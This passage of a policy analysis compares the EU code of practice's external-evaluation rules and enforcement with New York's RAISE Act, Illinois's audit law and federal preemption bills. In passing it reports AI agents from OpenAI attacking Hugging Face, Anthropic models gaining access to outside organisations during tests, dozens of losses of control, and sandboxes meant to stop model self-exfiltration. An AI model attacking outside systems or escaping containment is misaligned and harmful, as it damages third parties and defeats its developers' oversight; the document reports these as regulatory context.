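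The AI Office does not approve models in advance. A signatory must send the Office its report on a model by the time it releases the model. It can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and receives an interim report. The public may see only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

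### Two exceptions to external evaluation

A signatory does not need independent evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published or have gone through the full assessment. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from a negligible margin of error, and have no known differences that could materially increase the risk.

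This exception is reasonable in principle. A company that releases a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model would learn little from repeating every test, and under the code's recitals, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. A new flagship model could hardly qualify, since companies release flagships because they score higher.

One gap is that models released before July 2025 can serve as references without having gone through the code's full assessment. These included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the chairs named at the time as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Another is that a signatory may disregard minor capability gains that it judges do not materially increase the risk. If each model could be the reference for the next, ten releases that each gained two points on a benchmark would add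 up to 20 points without an outside test. The text seems to rule this out, though not directly, because a reference released since the code must have completed the full assessment, and the text treats an exempted model as having skipped parts of it.

The other exception applies when a signatory searches for qualified independent evaluators and fails to appoint any. The signatory must start searching early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it appoints none, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

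This exception gives developers more room, because it can apply to the most dangerous models. The chapter sets general standards for evaluators, including expertise, information security and a promise to protect trade secrets, but the developer decides who meets them. It specifies no minimum fee or number of evaluators. A company that offered poor terms could receive no suitable applications and release its model anyway, as long as it explained the lack of evaluators in its report.

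However, the explanation goes to a regulator that can investigate it, and a large developer would struggle to argue that no evaluator was available. Experts from 19 organisations attended an AI Office workshop on evaluator qualifications in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, the Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Common scores would make it harder to reject good applicants but could also shrink the pool. Evaluators must not depend financially on the company whose model they test, which may be difficult in a young industry whose main customers are a few AI companies. A strict reading of independence could therefore make failed searches more common.

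Even with these exceptions, the code demands more than SB 53 does. A signatory that used no outside evaluators has to show that one of the two exceptions applies, not just report that it used none.

### What changed between drafts

The Decoder reported that under the first draft, released in November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The word "sufficient" left open how much testing that meant.

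In March 2025, the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk. The drafters had removed key performance indicators (measurable compliance targets) and told readers not to expect them in the final version. They said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final version's chapter on systemic risk has ten commitments. It puts external evaluation in an appendix, but one of its main measures makes that appendix part of the evaluation duty.

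Compared with the first draft, the final text names the exceptions that excuse a developer, drops the word "sufficient" and no longer gives the AI Office as an example of an outside tester. It is also more specific about access, time, qualifications and the explanation a company must give if it uses no outside testers. The Office can still evaluate models because the Act separately gives it that power. The change is not simply a dilution, since the final duty is narrower in some respects and easier to enforce in others.

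In March 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, objected that the third draft of the code still contained burdensome external risk assessments. A month later, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large model providers had privileged access to the drafters, including dedicated workshops, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to take part. Their complaint shows unequal access, but not that this access changed the clause on evaluators.

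Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act also objected that the third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional. The final chapter partly addresses this objection by requiring signatories to consider such risks when they compile their own lists, but only the four named risks are included automatically.

The chairs defended the result as the best framework of its kind in the world, but acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They said several rounds of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts had shaped it. They also asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, to set up a channel for whistleblowers, and to keep the systemic-risk duties focused on the most advanced models.

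The duty to use outside evaluators thus survived industry opposition in Brussels, whereas legislators in California and New York removed similar duties from their bills. One likely reason is that European companies could not defeat the underlying mandate by blocking the code, because Article 56 of the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies still had leverage, since a code that no frontier developer signed would have been of little use. The possibility that they would refuse to sign gave the drafters a reason to keep the duties tolerable, and it is the main way something like forestalling could have worked here.

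### Who signed and who refused

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European developers, and the Safety and Security chapter may never apply to them.

The signatories' enthusiasm varied. Anthropic said in July 2025 that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which it had long supported. OpenAI linked its decision to sign to its plans to expand in Europe. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that parts of the Act and the code could slow European AI development, depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets. Mistral also signed, although its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations.

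xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions an overreach. As the Commission points out, xAI must therefore show by other means that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Its choice suggests that external evaluation was not the part of the code that it found most costly.

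Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. Part of his argument is hard to dismiss, because the code requires independent evaluators in most cases and Article 55 does not expressly mention them. The AI Office, however, holds that external evaluators are a key element of the duty in Article 55(1)(b) to assess and mitigate systemic risk, a duty the code spells out. If that reading prevails, Meta may still have to use external evaluators or explain why its own methods are just as good.

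### What a refusal cost

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies have reasons to do so. The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that providers outside the code might receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is far above SB 53's cap for a single violation.

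As of early December 2026, Meta had faced no public penalty for refusing to sign the code, and signing had not shielded other companies from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers publicly identified as having received safety requests from the Commission, are both signatories. Their agents' attacks on outside organisations are an obvious reason for those requests, so the comparison does not show that signing was worthless. It does suggest that a company's conduct matters more to the regulator than whether it signed.

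Companies had some choice about signing, since Meta declined and xAI signed only one chapter, but those that signed were also adapting to a law already in force. Most signatories signed after the text was final and within weeks of 2 August 2025, when the duties took effect, which fits the explanation that companies accept rules they regard as inevitable. The signatures are weak evidence of support for a testing mandate, because a company that disliked Article 55 had much the same reason to sign as one that welcomed it.

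Signing was still a substantive commitment, because signatories accepted a specific duty to hire outside evaluators before the AI Office had shown how it would read Article 55. They also accepted a common standard that binds their main rivals. A signature can be useful outside the EU too. OpenAI cited its own to argue for exemption from California's rules.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties in the first year, before its powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines. The Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it or order its recall, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported. CAISI, the AI Office's American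 counterpart, has no comparable authority.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Providers that refuse face fines. A 2026 implementing regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires the Commission to state in each access decision how and by when the provider must give access. It also allows the Commission to set minimum speeds so that a slow connection does not obstruct the tests.

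The AI Office's capacity is a weak point. Before these powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The code's chairs had supported expanding the safety unit to 100 and the full team implementing the Act to 200.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, described supervision until then as very cooperative. He concluded that the Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to have met its three chapters another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

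Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and divides them into two sets. One set covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, so staying away from the regulator had a visible consequence for them.

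The safety requests followed the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient, and that the Commission was investigating them. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, had not independently verified the report of an investigation.

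The European and Californian rules differ on incidents like these. Signatories to the EU code must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 would not usually require a report in that case. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to the outlet's earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act.

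But the Act may not cover what happens during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers consider testing outside its scope because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The code goes further, calling for risk assessment throughout development and for security measures that include sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop a model from copying itself out. If the lawyers are right, signatories have promised more about testing than the Commission can enforce with fines, and those promises are about as voluntary as the developers' own safety frameworks.

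There is little public evidence that the code has produced external evaluations. Outside groups test signatories' models, but no signatory appears to have publicly identified an evaluation as done to comply with the code. This does not show that companies have ignored the duty, because their reports go to the AI Office and they can omit sensitive details from published summaries. Every signatory's report on a covered model should already include any available external evaluations or explain their absence. The Office asked about external evaluation in its first requests, which suggests that it was not satisfied with the information it had or wanted to check it.

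The Commission is also preparing to run tests itself. A spokesperson said in September that it was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. In November, the Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, which give outsiders access similar to an employee's. The agenda includes how long evaluators should stay, which internal records they should see, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay their findings.

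The workshop could affect what signatories have to do even if the Commission never amends the code. The chapter requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", and it defines the state of the art as going beyond the practices that providers already accept. If the AI Office came to regard embedded evaluation as part of that standard, companies that signed in 2025 could face a more intrusive duty than any they were carrying out when they signed. A company whose only aim was to lock in mild rules would have had reason to avoid a standard that can rise.

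## New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law

New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law that shares most of its wording with California's SB 53. Other states should have cut their bills back to match SB 53 if it acted as a ceiling, or kept its duties and added more if it acted as a base. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill when SB 53 became law, and the governor then insisted on replacing most of it with California's text. Illinois kept California's duties and added a yearly independent audit.

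### What New York's legislature passed in June 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act came from state senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, who has since been a target of election spending backed by AI industry leaders. In his original memo on the bill, Bores wanted AI laboratories to have a safety plan, let a third party review it, disclose major security incidents and not fire employees who flag risks. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), legislators dropped the outside review and the whistleblower protections before the bill passed. Bores's office believed that state labour law already provided most of the whistleblower protections.

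The legislature approved the bill in June 2025, a month before Senator Wiener added transparency duties to California's SB 53. By then New York had already removed its audit duty, so SB 53's milder requirements cannot explain the removal.

The bill as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), still barred a large developer from deploying a model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. The bill set no numerical limit for unreasonable risk, so courts would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. But under this bill, unlike under SB 53, a company could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if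 it had followed its own safety plan.

The negotiated replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), removed the bar and changed much else.

| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
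| Unsafe models | No deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No bar; developers publish summaries of their risk assessments |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations; courts could also order changes | $1 million, then $3 million |
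| Oversight | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General can sue |

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from 2% of revenue to 0.2%, the same as in California.

The amended law keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline but applies it to fewer events. Under the June bill, developers would have had to report the theft of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls, or a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face in July 2026 could plausibly have met that description. The amended law uses SB 53's definition, under which a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury.

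Some changes strengthened the bill. The amended law lowers the threshold for catastrophic harm from 100 people to more than 50 and lets the new office write rules, including further reporting requirements. California gave its regulators no comparable power to add to developers' duties.

### Who asked for the rewrite

Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened the talks with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53. MultiState adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if it was not changed.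 A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will later pass "chapter amendments" to change it. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025 after reaching such a deal, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Hochul's proposal used California's 15-day reporting deadline, but legislators restored the shorter one. They also required developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas SB 53 requires only a description of how they "approach" them. Bores said the negotiators had "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety", contrary to what some in the industry were claiming. His remark is some evidence that opponents of the RAISE Act used California's law as an argument against going further, although he was not a neutral witness.

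Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes to the RAISE Act came after pressure from the technology industry. Ha (2025) reported in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* that the lobbying came before Hochul's proposal. Gounardes accused technology and venture capital interests of trying to write their own safety laws. But this timing does not show that lobbying caused the changes, because Hochul might have wanted amendments anyway. According to MultiState (2025), she has changed roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors.

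These accounts describe pressure from the industry as a whole and do not trace the rewrite to OpenAI or Anthropic. Both companies expressed measured support for the final law, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site whose articles are written by AI models. It quoted OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calling the combination of New York and California "a big step" toward alignment between states. By then, the New York law was close to one the companies already had to follow in California. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they wanted stricter regulation, and it does not show whether they had privately opposed the June bill.

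### The liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois

On 4 February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have limited lawsuits over AI disasters. A person harmed by a product can often sue on the ground that its maker was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), negligence would not have been enough if a frontier model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or autonomous criminal conduct. The developer would have been protected unless it acted intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had:

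- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
- published a transparency report at the time of release.

A developer could avoid even these conditions in several ways. It did not need new documents if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol of its own could qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety and security requirements. It could also qualify by agreeing to give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation, as long as the agency could release information about models already on the market. Complying with another state's substantially similar framework also counted.

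OpenAI had submitted models to CAISI since 2024, signed the EU code in 2025 and was already subject to SB 53. It could probably have qualified for the shield with little extra work, although it is not clear whether its CAISI agreement met the bill's terms on releasing information. SB 3444 would have protected companies from lawsuits in return for voluntary testing. That is much closer to what critics of the testing agreements fear than anything in SB 53, which leaves other legal remedies intact.

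Oddly, the shield could also have let a developer escape liability if its negligence contributed to 100 deaths in the ways the bill described, while a developer whose negligence contributed to 90 could still have been sued under ordinary law. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with legislators on bills to increase AI developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the approach was "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement.

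OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting the technology reach people and businesses in Illinois. The bill, including its liability shield, would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, however weak.

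Anthropic announced its opposition in April 2026. Cesar Fernandez, who spoke for the company on state policy, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have taken public positions. The disagreement is useful evidence because the shield would have protected Anthropic too, so a company that cared only about limiting its legal exposure would have had little reason to oppose it. However, Anthropic also had an interest in protecting its reputation for supporting safety laws.

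The bill never reached a final vote. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*. The Senate did the same to a separate AI safety bill that day under the same rule, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, so the move was probably procedural and not a judgment on the shield.

### What SB 315 requires

Five days later, the legislature passed SB 315, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same thresholds as SB 53 (10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue), the same duties to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and the same narrow definition of a critical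 safety incident. Developers must report such incidents within 72 hours, as in New York.

The new duty is the audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later, the developer must hire an independent third party every year. The auditor must:

1. decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements;
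2. describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements;
3. assess internal controls, including whether the company has named senior staff to carry out the framework and given them enough authority;
4. disclose the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

The developer and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on its findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

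Under the statute's wording, the Illinois audit covers compliance with "the requirements of this Section", and the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers appear in other sections. An auditor would still examine the company's incident response plans, because those belong in its framework. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the whole Act.

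Under SB 315, auditors check whether developers keep their own safety commitments, but the law does not mandate testing. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model for its ability to help with biological weapons and to add safeguards if the score passes 80. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test, recorded the score correctly and added the safeguards when required. But the law gives the auditor no standard for failing a company that set the threshold too high. As in California, the developer can also change the threshold by publishing the new framework with a justification.

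Even so, the audit would address a weakness in SB 53. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's internal assessments instead of relying on the company's public account. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. CSIS worried that bills like this could deter independent researchers from becoming auditors by exposing them to penalties, but the enacted penalty section applies only to large developers.

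The two Illinois bills also treat other laws differently. SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law or standard, but only if its incident reporting and audit requirements are equivalent or stricter. It leaves existing legal remedies in place, whereas SB 3444 would have restricted them. SB 315 does limit other laws in one way, by barring Illinois cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

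### OpenAI's support for the audits

On 15 July 2026, nine days after Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, OpenAI praised the California, New York and Illinois laws together. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company's chief global affairs officer listed independent audits among the core elements that states should adopt, and said that Illinois had complemented the other laws by requiring "independent verification of key disclosures". OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for states building a national standard by passing matching laws.

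The endorsement covered an audit duty that SB 53 lacks and that OpenAI did not have under SB 3444, the bill it had supported three months earlier. That counts against the view that the company will accept only rules that codify existing practice. But the statement came after a unanimous House vote and the governor's signature, too late to affect whether the bill passed, and the first audit was at least 17 months away. Lehane did not say whether the company had sought or resisted the audit duty during negotiations.

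He also warned of "policy creep" beyond the core elements and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. This position has a practical basis, since few states could test a frontier model for skill at cyberattacks. But it also means that OpenAI supported audits of what developers disclose while opposing state testing of the models themselves.

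Less is public about the other developers. In its statement against SB 3444, Anthropic favoured transparency laws that keep companies accountable, but the part Fortune quoted did not mention audits.

### What the pattern across states can show

CSIS found that modest state bills passed while stricter ones failed, based on six bills that it compared with the EU code, the Seoul commitments and a framework proposed by Anthropic. It suggested that SB 53's final, less controversial text may have had a "lock-in effect", after which New York's bill and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved toward that text.

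New York's deployment bar fits that explanation well. It passed the legislature before SB 53 became law and was dropped afterwards, when the governor proposed California's text instead. The audit duties fit less well. New York's legislators removed theirs too early for SB 53 to have been the cause, and Illinois adopted one eight months after California settled on a law without one. CSIS noted that Virginia and Connecticut had also recently enacted schemes for independent verification organizations. California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 813, its framework for independent audits.

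At least three explanations could account for mild bills passing while strict ones failed. Companies may have lobbied successfully against strict bills. Governors may have preferred lighter rules for their own reasons, as Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and Hochul's demands both suggest. States may also have feared losing federal money, since the Trump administration's July 2025 action plan recommended limiting some federal AI funding for states with burdensome rules. A text that another large state had already adopted would have looked safer. Any of these would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is not evidence for one over the others.

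Comparing the laws with industry practice is also difficult because companies did not develop that practice in isolation. Many published safety frameworks after making commitments to governments at the Seoul summit in 2024. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft laws and voluntary commitments in several places. A law may resemble what companies already do because they captured the legislature, or because earlier public pressure changed their practice.

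There are also few cases. Of the six state bills, only SB 1047 had clearly failed, while those in Michigan and Massachusetts were still pending. Much of the evidence against strict rules therefore consists of clauses that legislators removed from bills that later passed. Explaining why they removed a clause requires knowing who asked them to and what would have happened had it stayed.

In New York the answer to the second question is uncertain. Without SB 53, Hochul might have signed something close to the June bill, which would mean that California's law led New York to drop its bar on unsafe models. Or she might have vetoed the bill, which would mean that SB 53 gave legislators a text she would accept, to which they added a faster reporting deadline and a regulator with power to make rules. Her reported veto threat makes the second possibility credible, but a threat made in negotiations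 doesn't prove that she would have carried it out.

The evidence is mixed. SB 53 did not stop other states from requiring faster reports or outside audits, but neither New York nor Illinois set a limit on how dangerous a released model may be. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concluded that the three states' laws had created a de facto national compliance standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. That standard now includes an audit, but the Illinois law does not require developers to hire an auditor until January 2028, and Congress could replace the standard before then.

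## Federal bills and the override of state law

Congress could override the state laws, and since 2025 its members have proposed several ways to do so. The earliest proposal would have stopped states from regulating AI and created no federal duties. Two proposals from 2026 would create federal duties for developers but stop states from adding to them. A developer might endorse such a bill because it wants the duties or because it wants protection from state rules, and the endorsement alone does not show which reason applies. In November 2026, one of the sponsors outlined a version that would keep the duties and let states go further.

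### The ten-year ban and Anthropic's alternative

In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An attempt to override state laws through the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

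Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a *New York Times* essay that June, Dario Amodei called it too blunt for such a fast-changing technology and warned that it would stop states from acting while giving the country no national policy. Six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic published its own proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each new model, and make it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic suggested possible cut-offs of about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital. Senator Wiener added similar duties to SB 53 the same month.

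A company that only wanted to avoid regulation should have welcomed the moratorium, which required nothing of developers. Anthropic's opposition is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its endorsement of SB 53, a law that placed little burden on it. But Amodei also wrote in his essay that a federal transparency standard could supersede state laws. He objected to overriding state laws without a federal standard to replace them, but could accept it in exchange for a rule close to what Anthropic already did.

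The White House then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) quotes the head of a privacy group arguing that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway.

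The administration had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill resembling SB 53, with the same thresholds, a public safety plan and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A light transparency bill of the kind some developers had endorsed elsewhere failed because the federal government thought it too strong. Legislatures may be able to pass only weak laws in states where that pressure works.

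### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year would have to publish safety frameworks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Organizations licensed by CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, would audit these developers. For three years, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but they could still regulate how people and businesses use AI.

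According to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. It would also "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, although Roll Call pointed out that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The term is partly accurate because state attorneys general could enforce the federal version, but state legislators could no longer strengthen it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also says the draft could preempt all three frontier laws.

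According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the federal duties would expire after three years, along with the freeze on state laws. Developers that wanted continued protection would have to negotiate with Congress again, by which time the public might want stricter rules. The temporary freeze would therefore be less useful than a permanent one to developers trying to forestall regulation.

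The draft also left release decisions with the companies. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from a professional association for privacy specialists, said the draft's rules were arguably stronger than the state laws but relied on private audits, with no licensing and no government veto over a model's release.

According to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), two technology trade groups, BSA and ITI, supported the draft. Business and technology groups had opposed SB 53, which imposed lighter requirements but gave them no relief from other states' rules. This suggests that the industry would accept more regulation if it came with preemption. The evidence is limited, however, because the groups were not all the same and the industry's position may have changed in the nine months between the two bills.

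Opposition came from both parties. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called it a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the provision, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported.

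The legislators warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". The draft distinguished between developing a model and using it, but that distinction is hard to apply. A state might, for example, require companies to test chatbots for harm to children before offering them to the public. Legislators would see this as a rule about a product's use, but a company could argue that it dictates how developers must train and test their models.

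The draft appeared eight days after the Illinois legislature passed its audit law. Although that timing fits an effort to halt the states as they became more demanding, the sponsors had probably not written the draft in response to Illinois, since Roll Call described it as long expected.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors introduced the parts on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee developers and sorts those developers into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the one below.

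| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report on each new model; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit of compliance with it; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use |
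| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

The spending test would cover some companies that SB 53 misses. A laboratory that earned $60 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under the federal bill but would fall far below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

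The bill also covers more incidents than the state laws do. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, and any unauthorized access to its weights, even if nobody was hurt, which the state laws generally do not require. They would have 72 hours to do so, down from 15 days in the June draft, according to Tech Times. On a plain reading, if frontier models were involved, OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face and each of the 80-odd losses of control during testing that California says the company has admitted to.

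Like the one in Illinois, the yearly audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework. The assessment of very large developers goes further, because the outside organization must judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that ensures a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

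None of the three state laws contains this kind of safety standard, but the standard becomes easier to meet as models become more valuable. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. The model passes if its expected benefits are $50 billion, but an equally dangerous model with expected benefits of $5 billion fails. Estimates of both the expected loss and the expected benefits would be very uncertain, and the developer would know more about them than the assessor.

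Failing the assessment would not automatically stop a release. The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor what it will do about recommended corrections, the assessor gives an opinion on the plan a week later, and Commerce receives both. The bill sets penalties for developers that don't hire an assessor, deny it access or misreport their plans. Falling short of the standard is not itself a listed violation, although the Under Secretary could write further rules on corrective action.

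If the danger were imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

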